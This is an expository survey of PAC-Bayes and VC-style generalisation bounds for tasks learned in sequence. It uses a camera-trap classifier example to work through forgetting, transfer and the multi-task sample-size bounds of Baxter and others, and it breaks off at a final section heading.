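# PAC-Bayes and VC-style generalisation bounds for tasks learned in sequence: what they promise and where they fail

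## Learning tasks in order, and what a generalisation bound states

Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the study of machine learning models that learn a series of tasks one after another. A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Most such theorems concern one task and one batch of data. Two of the main families are uniform-convergence bounds, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 (the "VC" in "VC dimension"), and PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s. PAC is short for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee allows a small chance of failure and a small error. Researchers have since extended both families to sequences of tasks. How far the extensions reach depends on details of the single-task proofs, so this section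 describes what one might want to bound and then covers those proofs first.

A conservation group might use an image classifier to mark photographs from motion-triggered cameras as "animal" or "no animal". Every Monday the group moves the cameras to a new site, volunteers label 10,000 photographs from it, and an engineer retrains the same classifier on them. Week 1 is a forest, week 2 a marsh, week 3 a snowfield. A *task* is a probability distribution over labelled examples, so each site defines a task, and the 10,000 labelled photographs are a sample from it. The *risk* of a classifier on a task is its expected loss on a new example. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate on new photographs from that site. The *empirical risk* is the average loss on the sample. The engineer can compute the empirical risk but wants to know the risk.

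Here $h_i$ is the classifier after week $i$, $R_i(h)$ is the risk of a classifier $h$ on task $i$, $\hat R_i(h)$ is its empirical risk on week $i$'s sample, and $T$ is the number of weeks so far.

### Four quantities a bound may control

The engineer may only care how well the classifier works at the site where the cameras now stand. Adding up those risks week by week gives the *cumulative loss*,

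$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i(h_i),$$

which is the quantity that Friedman and Meir, in *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, set out to bound. Each term concerns a task whose sample has just arrived. When the engineer needs the bound for week 7, the week 7 photographs are all on the disk, and nothing older has to be. In this respect cumulative loss is the easiest of the four.

If the group instead goes back to old sites and wants one classifier that works at all of them, the natural target is the *average loss over all tasks at the end*, $\frac1T\sum_i R_i(h_T)$, which uses the final classifier in every term. The engineer now needs evidence about the forest in week 12 but has only the data someone chose to store. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) keeps representative examples of each task and uses them to compute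 its bounds. Some storage is hard to avoid, because a learner that must stay good at $k$ tasks needs, in general, memory that grows linearly with $k$, as *Memory bounds for continual learning* (Peng, Chen and Papadimitriou) proves.

*Forgetting* is a difference between two risks on the same old task: the risk now, minus the risk just after the classifier learned the task. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, average it over the old tasks,

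$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big[R_i(h_T)-R_i(h_i)\big],$$

and also take the expectation over the random draw of the data and the randomness of training. They then split each difference into three pieces by adding and subtracting empirical risks:

$$\big[R_i(h_T)-\hat R_i(h_T)\big]+\big[\hat R_i(h_T)-\hat R_i(h_i)\big]+\big[\hat R_i(h_i)-R_i(h_i)\big].$$

Suppose the forest classifier misclassifies 4% of its training photographs and 6% of fresh ones in week 1, and after it is trained on the marsh, these figures rise to 15% and 18%. Forgetting is the rise from 6% to 18%, or 12 percentage points, which can be split into $(18 - 15) + (15 - 4) + (4 - 6) = 3 + 11 - 2$. The 3 and the $-2$ come from gaps between risk and empirical risk, which theorems can bound. The 11 is the rise in error on the old training photographs, which the engineer can measure directly if they are still available. The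 4% could have been recorded in week 1, but finding the 15% requires running the new classifier on the old photographs.

Many practical methods discard the old task's sample. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, therefore seek an upper bound on forgetting that uses the new task's sample, since the learner has that one. They treat the current model's risk on an old task as a separate quantity and call it "backward transfer", though "old-task loss" is plainer. The published version describes the methods its bounds cover as "exemplar-free", meaning that they keep no old examples.

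The average loss at the end equals the cumulative loss divided by $T$, plus $(T-1)/T$ times the forgetting. If the marsh risk after week 2 is 4%, the two fresh-task risks average 5%. Half of the 12 points of forgetting adds 6 points, so the final average over both sites is 11%. A bound on forgetting alone is of little use, because a classifier that guesses at random in both week 1 and week 12 has forgotten nothing. Forgetting can also be negative, if training on the marsh photographs improves the classifier's performance on forests.

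The remaining case is the site the group has not visited yet. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2014) defines *transfer risk* as the expected risk on a new task after the learner trains on a sample from that task, using whatever it carried over from earlier ones. The bound has to hold when the learner decides what to carry over, before it has any data from the new site, so all the evidence comes from other tasks. That evidence can't support a useful bound unless the old and new tasks are related. The usual assumption is that tasks are drawn from an unknown distribution over tasks, called a *task environment*.

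### Counting hypotheses

Now to a single week. Let $m$ be the number of examples, and fix one classifier $h$ before looking at any of them. Its losses on the $m$ photographs are independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose expectation is the risk, so their average should land near the risk. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact. For every $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tm(R(h)-\hat R(h))}\big]\le e^{mt^2/8}.$$

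Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, goes from here to a bound in two steps. Markov's inequality (a non-negative random quantity rarely exceeds its mean by a large factor) turns the line above into

$$\Pr\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)>s\big]\le e^{mt^2/8-mts},$$

and the choice $t=4s$ makes the right-hand side as small as it can be, namely $e^{-2ms^2}$. Setting this equal to a failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives a gap of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. With 10,000 photographs and $\delta=0.05$ the gap is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

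This guarantee covers only a classifier picked before seeing the data. In practice, engineers pick the one that did best on the sample, and doing best is partly luck. Suppose a million classifiers each label photographs by tossing coins. All have a risk of 50%, yet on 10,000 photographs the luckiest will score about 52.4% correct, and training will select it. The remedy is to require the gap between sample error and risk to be small for every classifier in the class at once, which is called *uniform convergence*. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, compares it to a stronger law of large numbers. The ordinary law covers any one fixed hypothesis, while the uniform law covers all of them together, including the one chosen using the data.

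For a class of $M$ classifiers the union bound is enough. The probability that at least one of $M$ bad events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, here $Me^{-2ms^2}$. Setting this sum equal to $\delta$ gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a million classifiers and 10,000 photographs, the bound on the gap is 0.029. The bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, so going from one classifier to a million raises it by less than two percentage points. The bound is fairly tight in this case, since the coin-tossing classifiers reach a gap of about 0.024.

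The 95% refers to the draw of the sample. If the group could repeat week 1 many times with fresh photographs, the inequality would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 95% is not the probability that the bound holds for the particular classifier the engineer ended up with. The failure probability can be split across weeks in the same way as across classifiers. For all 52 bounds of a year to hold together with 95% confidence, each week gets a failure probability of $0.05/52$, which raises the gap from 0.029 to 0.032. A chain of ordinary single-task bounds therefore gives a fairly tight bound on cumulative loss.

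A bound like this depends only on the sample, the size of the class and $\delta$, so one can compute it and report, for example, "risk at most 6.9%, with 95% confidence". Alquier calls such bounds *empirical* and contrasts them with *oracle bounds*, which compare the learner's risk with the smallest risk in the class. Computing an oracle bound requires knowing the data distribution, but the bound shows how close a method will come to that smallest risk as data accumulate.

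A bound can be computable but uninformative. If a classifier has a million weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such classifiers. With 10,000 photographs, the formula gives a gap of about 5.9, that is, an error rate of at most 590%. The literature calls such a bound *vacuous*, because it is true but no error rate can exceed 100% anyway. This theorem, applied to this class and this sample, therefore gives no evidence about whether the classifier generalises well or badly.

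### When the class is infinite

Classifiers used in practice have real-valued weights, so $M$ is infinite and the formula above gives no finite bound. Uniform-convergence theory replaces $M$ with the number of different ways the hypotheses can label a sample of a given size.

A class of two-label classifiers *shatters* a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of those points. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on one line, because they can produce all eight labellings. They shatter no set of four points. For example, no line separates two diagonally opposite corners of a square from the other two. Lines in the plane therefore have VC dimension 3. Linear classifiers with a threshold on nine measurements of a photograph have VC dimension 10.

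The use of this number comes from a combinatorial fact, Sauer's lemma. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ points (with $n\ge d$) in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. For large $n$ that is far below the $2^n$ labellings that exist. The proof of the bound compares the real sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, which makes $2m$ points in all, and applies a union bound to the labellings of these points in place of the classifiers. The logarithm of their number is at most $d\ln(2em/d)$, and this expression duly turns up in the theorem. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, gives it in this form: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

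$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{32}{m}\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac4\delta\right)}.$$

With $d=10$, $m=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $2em/d$ is about 54,366 and its logarithm is 10.90, so the bracket is $109.0+4.4=113.4$. Multiplying by $32/100{,}000$ gives 0.0363, and the square root is 0.19. Any practitioner would consider a hundred thousand examples very comfortable for a classifier with ten degrees of freedom, yet the bound on its error is 19 percentage points above its training error. With one week's 10,000 photographs the gap is 0.54, and with 1,000 it is 1.47, which is vacuous.

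Much of the 0.19 comes from the proof technique. The finite-class bound has $1/(2m)$ where this one has $32/m$, a factor of 64 under the root and so a factor of 8 in the gap. With the smaller constant, the gap would be 0.024. The formula is more reliable for how the gap scales than for its size. The gap scales roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$ and depends only on the class and the sample size, so it is the same for every classifier in the class, sensible or not.

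Baxter cautions that the theorem limits the difference between risk and empirical risk but does not make either of them small. If no linear rule on nine measurements can distinguish a fox from a bush, the engineer will get a reliable guarantee, but the error rate it describes will be high.

Shattering makes sense for yes-or-no labels. For losses that vary continuously, such as a squared error or a probability score, the corresponding tool is a *cover*. Two hypotheses whose losses differ by a hair do not need separate entries in the union bound, so one picks a finite set of functions such that every loss function in the class lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some member of the set. The size of the smallest such set is the *covering number*. Baxter measures the distance between two functions as the average absolute difference between their losses under a data distribution, and takes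 the largest covering number over all distributions, which he calls the capacity $\mathcal C(\varepsilon)$. His theorem then asks for

$$m\ge\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4\,\mathcal C(\varepsilon/16)}{\delta}$$

examples (and never fewer than $16/\varepsilon^2$) to guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that no hypothesis has a risk more than $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk. The logarithm of the capacity sits where $\ln M$ sat before.

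Suppose a model has ten weights between 0 and 1, and moving every weight by at most some small amount changes the loss by no more than that amount. For a gap of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cover must be accurate to $0.1/16=0.00625$. A grid with 80 values per weight achieves this, so the capacity is at most $80^{10}$, and the theorem requires about 308,000 examples. The logarithm of the capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, so large networks require many more examples. One can cover a set of hypothesis classes as well as a set of hypotheses, and proofs about unseen tasks rely on this.

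### McAllester's bound

The union bound above gives every classifier an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$. Nothing forces this. Choose any probability distribution $P$ over a countable class and give classifier $h$ the share $\delta P(h)$. The shares still add up to $\delta$, and the same derivation yields, for every $h$ at once,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}},$$

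a result that McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, uses as his starting point. If $P$ is uniform over $M$ classifiers, this is the finite-class bound again. If $P$ favours classifiers that the engineer expects to work, those get a tighter guarantee and the rest pay for it. $P$ bears the name *prior*, although nobody has to believe in it. A foolish prior makes the bound loose and leaves it true.

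With real-valued weights a typical prior gives every single classifier probability zero, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory gets round this by evaluating a distribution over classifiers in place of one classifier. The learner looks at the sample and outputs a distribution $Q$, called the *posterior*; it need not come from Bayes' rule. For each new photograph it draws a classifier at random from $Q$ and uses that classifier's answer. The cost of $Q$ is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior,

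$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}(h)\right],$$

the average, over classifiers drawn from $Q$, of the logarithm of how much more weight $Q$ gives them than $P$ did. It is zero when $Q=P$ and positive otherwise. If $Q$ is the prior cut down to a region that held a fraction $p$ of the prior's weight, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. If both are bell curves of the same width, it is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations.

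McAllester proves that for any prior fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln m+2}{2m-1}},$$

where $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are averages over classifiers drawn from $Q$. Take a divergence of 100, the week's 10,000 photographs and $\delta=0.05$. The numerator is $100+3.0+9.2+2=114.2$, the denominator is 19,999, and the square root is 0.076. If the randomised classifier makes 4% errors on the sample, its risk is at most 11.6%.

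The number of weights does not appear in this calculation. A divergence of 100 corresponds to Gaussians whose centres lie about 14 standard deviations apart, which can happen with ten weights or ten million. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, offered results of this kind as an alternative to the VC dimension. Their appeal is that the bound depends on where training ended up, whereas the VC bound depends on everywhere it could have ended up. However, the guarantee applies to a randomised classifier. A fixed classifier can be obtained by taking the majority vote under $Q$. Its risk is at most twice that of the randomised classifier, because whenever the majority vote is wrong, classifiers holding at least half the weight of $Q$ are wrong.

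The proof requires a prior $P$ that does not depend on the sample. For each fixed $h$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected value, over samples, of an exponential of the gap $R(h)-\hat R(h)$. The proof then averages this over classifiers drawn from $P$ and swaps the order of the two averages, which is valid only if $P$ is the same for every sample. Next, a general inequality bounds the average gap under any $Q$ using the average exponential under $P$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Because this inequality holds for all $Q$ simultaneously, the learner may choose $Q$ after seeing the data.

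The PAC-Bayes bound can fail if the prior is chosen using the training data. Suppose an engineer builds a lookup table that gives the correct label for each of 10,000 training photographs and answers "no animal" for every other photograph, then uses it as both prior and posterior. The divergence and the empirical risk are both zero, so the formula gives an error of at most 2.7%. If half of all new photographs show an animal, the true error is 50%.

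Splitting the sample lets data shape the prior while keeping the bound valid. Suppose 5,000 photographs are used to choose $P$ and the other 5,000 to compute the bound, so that $m$ in the formula drops to 5,000. If the better prior reduces the divergence from 100 to 10, the gap still falls from 0.076 to 0.048. But as *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) points out, the width of the final interval depends only on the examples that were not used to build the prior. Losing the other examples matters a good deal if each week's posterior is to become the next week's prior.

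### One distribution, and then another

Both families of bounds assume that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls this the key assumption behind PAC-Bayes bounds, and Sterkenburg likewise describes VC theory as assuming a fixed distribution but nothing about its form. Hoeffding's inequality relies on the examples being independent, and the average loss on the training sample estimates the loss on later data because both come from the same distribution.

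The second part no longer holds once the cameras move. A bound from the forest week applies only to photographs of the forest. The classifier may have learned that a brown patch on green means an animal, and it could be wrong on every snowfield photograph without contradicting the bound. Refining the single-task theorem won't help, because the forest sample carries no information about snow unless one assumes some link between the two.

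With old tasks the damage is of another kind. Uniform convergence in week 1 covered every classifier in the class, and that includes the classifier that the engineer will have in week 12, although eleven weeks of other data went into it. So the inequality

$$R_1(h_{12})\le\hat R_1(h_{12})+\text{gap}$$

remains true, with the gap from week 1. The PAC-Bayes bound survives in the same way, as long as the divergence runs from the week 12 posterior back to the week 1 prior. What the engineer may lack is the number $\hat R_1(h_{12})$, which takes the forest photographs to compute. The theorem has outlived its input. If all the old samples are still on the disk, one can even pool them. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples and does not require identical distributions, so the average loss over the pooled photographs is a sound estimate of the average risk over all sites. Ten weeks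 of photographs then give $m=100{,}000$, and the VC gap of 0.19 applies to the average over the ten sites. It guarantees nothing about any one of them.

The independence assumption is also easily violated, and practitioners have less control over it than the notation suggests. Ten photographs of the same fox, taken in one burst, give little more information than one. If the group picks the next site because the classifier did badly at the last one, the tasks also depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues assume that samples are independent both within and across tasks. Friedman and Meir assume independent examples within each task but allow tasks to be related, whether that helps or hurts learning, which is closer to how the camera group would behave.

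For future sites, we have no sample and no earlier theorem that applies. The standard approach is to assume that tasks are drawn independently from one fixed environment, just as photographs are drawn independently from one site. A season of cameras then gives a sample of a few dozen tasks, no matter how many thousands of photographs each task contains.

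## Uniform-convergence proofs about tasks not yet seen

After a season, the camera group has data from a few dozen sites, and the engineer wants to use it at the next one. A single fixed classifier may not be enough, since snow and marsh can need different ones, and training a whole network from scratch at every site takes many labelled photographs. Baxter models a middle course, in which the learner carries over a *hypothesis space*, the set of classifiers it will search once the new photographs arrive. It picks this space from a *family* of spaces that the engineer fixes in advance. A good space is small enough to search with little data but still contains a decent classifier for most sites.

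Neural-network features are the standard example. The early layers of a network turn each photograph into, say, ten numbers, and a final layer with eleven weights turns those numbers into "animal" or "no animal". Fix the early layers, and the classifiers one gets by varying the final layer form a hypothesis space. Every other setting of the early layers gives another space, and together they make up the family. (PAC-Bayes proofs about new tasks carry over a prior instead of a space, and use a distribution over priors, called a hyperprior, in place of the family.)

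Baxter assumes that the tasks come independently from an environment $Q$, and he scores a space $\mathcal H$ by

$$R_Q(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_P(h)\Big],$$

the risk of the best classifier in the space, averaged over tasks $P$. This is more lenient than transfer risk, because it uses the best classifier for each site whether or not a week's photographs would lead the learner to it. The cost of finding that classifier comes on top. The single-task covering bound takes care of it, and now only the chosen space has to be covered, which can be far smaller than the whole family.

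The learner cannot compute $R_Q$. It has $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each, and can look for a space with a low value of

$$\hat R(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\hat R_i(h).$$

This can mislead if the $n$ sites do not represent the environment, or if the $m$ photographs from a site do not represent that site.

### Two covers, and the numbers they give

Baxter's proof goes through an intermediate quantity, $\frac1n\sum_i\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_i(h)$, which is the best true risk averaged over the $n$ observed sites.

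To relate the environment to these sites, he treats a whole task as one example. Each space $\mathcal H$ defines a function $\mathcal H^*$ that maps a task to the lowest risk available in $\mathcal H$, a number between 0 and 1, just as each classifier defines a function that maps a photograph to a loss. The $n$ sites take the place of the $m$ photographs. Uniform convergence requires a cover of the set $\mathbb H^*$ of all these functions. The distance between two spaces is the average absolute difference between their best risks, so two feature maps that compute quite different things are close if their best risks are about equal at nearly every site.

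The step from the true risks at the $n$ sites to the empirical ones uses a cover of a different set, $\mathbb H^n_l$. This set contains the average loss $\frac1n\sum_i\ell(h_i(x_i),y_i)$ for every list of classifiers $h_1,\dots,h_n$ that all come from the same space. Because the classifiers must share a space, the set can be much smaller than it would be if each classifier could come from anywhere in the family. Any saving from learning the tasks together enters the theorem through the size of this set.

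Each step is an application of the single-task covering theorem, and each gets half of the permitted error $\varepsilon$ and half of the failure probability $\delta$. Putting $\varepsilon/2$ and $\delta/2$ into the earlier formula gives Baxter's two conditions:

$$n\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal C(\varepsilon/32,\mathbb H^*)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

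$$m\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{n\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,\mathcal C(\varepsilon/32,\mathbb H^n_l)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

If both hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every space in the family satisfies $R_Q(\mathcal H)\le\hat R(\mathcal H)+\varepsilon$.

For an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and covers of size one, so that there is effectively nothing to choose between, $256/\varepsilon^2$ is 25,600 and the logarithm of $8/0.05$ is 5.08, so the theorem requires about 130,000 tasks. With that many tasks, the first expression for $m$ is about 1, so the floor of $64/\varepsilon^2$ applies and each task needs 6,400 examples. At one site a week, the group would need about 2,500 years, and its volunteers would have to label about 830 million photographs.

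Most of this comes from the proof technique. If the family had only one member and the engineer knew the best achievable risk at each site, Hoeffding's inequality would give the same guarantee from 150 sites, since $\ln(1/0.05)/(2\cdot 0.1^2) \approx 150$. The floor of 6,400 examples is also an artefact of the proof, which applies Chebyshev's inequality without accounting for the averaging over $n$ tasks.

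Even with better constants, the bound remains impractical for a large family. If the early layers have 100,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, there are $2^{100{,}000}$ feature maps. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the maps then require $(69{,}315+3)/0.02$, or about 3.5 million, sites. More photographs from the same sites would not reduce this number, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of each site.

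Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over sites. Suppose the chosen features allow an average training error of 4% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so that $R_Q$ is at most 0.14. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit the share of bad tasks. In this example, the probability that even the best final layer has an error of 50% or more at the next site is at most $0.14/0.5$, or 28%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out errors that high at a quarter of all sites.

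### What shared features save

For the sites already in the data, the arithmetic is much kinder. Say there are $G$ feature maps and $K$ possible final layers. A list of $n$ classifiers with common features then takes one of $G\cdot K^n$ forms, and the group has $nm$ independent photographs. The finite-class bound limits the gap between average risk and average training error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\frac1n\ln(G/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

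The bound's term for the shared features is divided by the number of tasks, but its term for each task's final layer is not. With a million possible final layers, the $2^{100{,}000}$ feature maps from before and 10,000 photographs per site, the bound on the gap is 1.86 for one site, which is vacuous. It falls to 0.26 for 52 sites and 0.064 for 1,000 sites, and with more sites it approaches 0.026, the value for known features.

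Baxter's conference paper *Learning Internal Representations* (1995) stated this pattern for general losses. When $n$ tasks share features, each needs $O(a+b/n)$ examples, compared with $O(a+b)$ when the learner treats them separately, where $a$ measures the complexity of the final layers and $b$ that of the features. In the later journal paper, Baxter works this out for networks with $k$ features and $W$ weights in the early layers, assuming bounded weights and smooth activation functions. Picking one approximate feature map and then an approximate final layer for each task is enough to cover the average loss over $n$ tasks. The logarithm of the capacity is therefore proportional to $(k+1)n+W$, and dividing by $n$ shows that the number of examples needed per task scales as $k+1+W/n$. With ten features and 100,000 early weights, this expression is 100,011 for one task, 1,934 for 52 tasks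 and 21 for 10,000.

The benefit of learning tasks together depends on how the weights are divided between the shared and final layers. *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), written in the mid-1990s but posted in 2019, defines the $n$-task gain as the number of examples needed to learn one task alone divided by the number needed per task when $n$ tasks are learned together. In its worst-case analysis, the gain always lies between 1 and $n$. For the network just described and 52 tasks, it is about 51.7. With most of the weights in the final layers instead, 100 in the shared layers and 10,000 in each final layer, the gain drops to 1.01 because very little of what each task must learn is shared.

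Sharing features can also bring no gain when there are too few tasks. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs with $d$ measurements, $k$ shared features that are linear combinations of them, and a separate linear classifier with a threshold for each task. With $t\le k$ tasks, the VC dimension of the combined class is exactly $t(d+1)$, the same as for $t$ unrelated problems, because every task can have a feature to itself and the requirement to share restricts nothing. Beyond $k$ tasks, the dimension grows in proportion to $dk+kt$, so the features' contribution per task, $dk/t$, falls as tasks are added.

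Baxter's $k+1+W/n$ for smooth networks is an upper bound, and an upper bound that falls with $n$ does not prove that the real requirement falls. For yes-or-no labels Baxter supplies the other half. He defines an analogue of the VC dimension, $d_{\mathbb H}(n)$, as the largest $m$ for which some table with $n$ rows of $m$ inputs can receive all $2^{nm}$ labellings, when each row has its own classifier but all the classifiers come from one space. For networks of threshold units, $d_{\mathbb H}(n)$ grows as $k+1+W/n$, up to constants and a logarithm. Leaving aside terms in $\delta$, any algorithm with fewer than $d_{\mathbb H}(n)/(616\,\varepsilon^2)$ examples per task will, for some set of $n$ tasks, miss the best achievable average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$. (The result covers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ below 1/64.)

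The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, but at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the sufficient number of examples, $176\,d_{\mathbb H}(n)\ln(22/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, is about 830,000 times the necessary number. The theory therefore establishes how the number of examples required changes with $n$, $k$ and $W$, but determines the number itself only within a wide range.

It also covers only a fixed list of tasks. For features that should work on new tasks, Baxter's upper bound on the number of training tasks needed is proportional to $W$. He could not prove a matching lower bound and suspects that the upper bound is weak. In his earlier experiments with Peter Bartlett, features with several hundred thousand parameters, trained on 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify some 2,600 characters not used in training. A bound proportional to $W$ would require training on hundreds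 of thousands of characters, ignoring constant factors.

*Learning Model Bias* includes a smaller experiment that shows how the features change as tasks are added. The inputs were strings of ten bits with between one and four ones, and the label depended only on the number of ones, which leaves fourteen non-trivial functions as possible tasks. After training on one task with 131 examples, the network made no errors, but its features did not distinguish strings with two, three and four ones, because the task did not require that distinction. With five tasks of 31 examples each, the groups separated, and with thirteen tasks the separation was perfect. This trend agrees with the theory. But thirteen random draws from fourteen functions cover about nine of them on average, which leaves only about five as new tasks, so the experiment is a weak test of whether features carry over to a rich environment.

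### Tasks related by a transformation

Baxter's theorem doesn't define what it means for tasks to be related. He remarks that relatedness only has meaning relative to a family of hypothesis spaces. If the family includes the space of all possible classifiers, then all tasks are related, and knowing this is useless. Ben-David and Borbely (2008) give an explicit definition in *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees*. Given a set $\mathcal F$ of transformations of the inputs, two tasks are $\mathcal F$-related if some transformation in $\mathcal F$ turns the distribution of one into that of the other.

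Suppose each site has a heat sensor that produces one number, animals show up in 50 separate bands of readings, and each sensor has its own unknown calibration offset. The transformations are then shifts along the scale. Classifiers made of 50 bands have VC dimension 100. But once the engineer has learned the pattern of bands from the earlier sites, only the new sensor's offset is left to find, so the search covers only shifted copies of that pattern. Sliding a pattern with 100 edges past ten readings changes their labels at most 1,000 times, which produces at most 1,001 of the 1,024 possible labellings. The shifted copies therefore cannot shatter ten points, and their VC dimension is at most 9.

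In general, the learner first uses the samples from all tasks to choose a set of classifiers that are transformations of each other (an equivalence class), then uses the new task's sample to choose one classifier from that set. Under this definition, the best achievable risk within the set is the same for every task, because if one shift of the pattern suits the forest sensor, another suits the marsh sensor exactly as well. An average over tasks therefore also estimates this risk for each task. *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* contrasts this with Baxter's bounds for a list of tasks, which limit only their average error.

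Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022), in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, apply the framework to tasks that arrive one after another. Their theorem on *forward transfer*, the use of old tasks to help a new one, requires

$$\frac{64}{\varepsilon_1^2}\Big[2d_{\max}\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon_1}+\ln\frac8\delta\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{88}{\varepsilon_2^2}\Big[2d_{\mathcal H}(n)\ln\frac{22}{\varepsilon_2}+\frac12\ln\frac8\delta\Big]$$

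examples of the new task and of each old task respectively. Here $d_{\max}$ is the largest VC dimension of any equivalence class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk on the new task is then within $2(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$ of the lowest risk that any classifier in the full class can reach.

With both dimensions at 10, both errors at 0.05 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the new task needs about 2.9 million examples and every old task about 4.4 million, for an excess error of up to 0.2. Transfer may not even reduce the number of examples needed for the new task. An engineer who ignores the old tasks can use the whole error allowance on the new one, and by a formula of the same form needs fewer than 2.9 million examples if the full class has a VC dimension below about 47. In the sensor example, transfer reduces the requirement for the new site because the dimensions are 9 and 100, but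 it would not if they were 10 and 40.

The old-task formula has the same constants as Baxter's for yes-or-no labels, except in one term. Baxter has $\frac1n\ln\frac4\delta$ where Benavides-Prado and Riddle have $\frac12\ln\frac8\delta$. The 8 comes from splitting $\delta$ between two steps, and the $\frac12$ is correct for two tasks and slightly larger than necessary for more. These differences hardly matter, since the term contributes 2.5 to a bracket of 124.

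The difference in how $d_{\mathcal H}(n)$ is defined matters more. Benavides-Prado and Riddle define it as the largest VC dimension of a single equivalence class, so it equals $d_{\max}$ and does not depend on $n$. Baxter's quantity also reflects the difficulty of finding the right space, and he proves that it is at least the VC dimension of the full class divided by $n$ (rounded down). For two old sensors, this gives a value of at least 50 instead of 9, and the requirement per old sensor rises from 3.9 million examples to 21.5 million. The two definitions agree when the number of tasks is large enough, as Benavides-Prado and Riddle note, citing Ben-David and Borbely, but they can differ greatly early in a sequence, when a continual learner most needs the help.

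In this theory, *backward transfer* means using a new task to improve the solution to an old one. The theorem is the same with the old and new tasks swapped. The learner still needs the old task's own sample to pick the final classifier, and each task keeps its own classifier. The theorem therefore describes what a learner can gain by returning to an old task, but it does not bound how much a single shared network forgets.

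For a whole sequence, Benavides-Prado and Riddle add up the error allowances. Task $i$ of $n$ may exceed its benchmark by $(i-1)\varepsilon_f+(n-i)\varepsilon_b$, where $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_b$ are the allowances for one forward and one backward transfer. This sum grows with the number of tasks, so the bounds get worse, although Benavides-Prado and Riddle conclude that they improve. A larger upper bound is not evidence of a larger benefit. If each allowance is 0.2, every task in a sequence of six gets an allowance of $5\times0.2=1$, and the bound is vacuous. Their result on later tasks is similarly weak. It limits the risk after more tasks to the risk after fewer plus some slack, so the risk can still increase. An engineer who still has all the old samples can get a better bound by applying the forward theorem once to all of them together, which keeps the allowance at 0.2.

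Their experiment is more encouraging than the theorem for sequences, though it has little to do with the sample counts. A network with ten hidden units learned noisy versions of three straight lines and a parabola from 30 points each, a quarter of which they held back for testing. They measured the share of variance explained, $R^2$:

| Transfer | Learned alone | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| First line to second line | 0.874 | 0.892 |
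| Second line back to first line | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| First line to parabola | 0.783 | 0.432 |
| Parabola back to first line | 0.846 | 0.704 |

The second line is the first with its input shifted by 5, so the two are related in exactly the theory's sense, and transfer between them helped. Transfer between the line and the parabola did a lot of damage, which supports treating relatedness as a real condition that engineers should check. Backward transfer also produced a larger gain than forward transfer, although the theory had led Benavides-Prado and Riddle to expect the opposite.

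### A handful of examples per task

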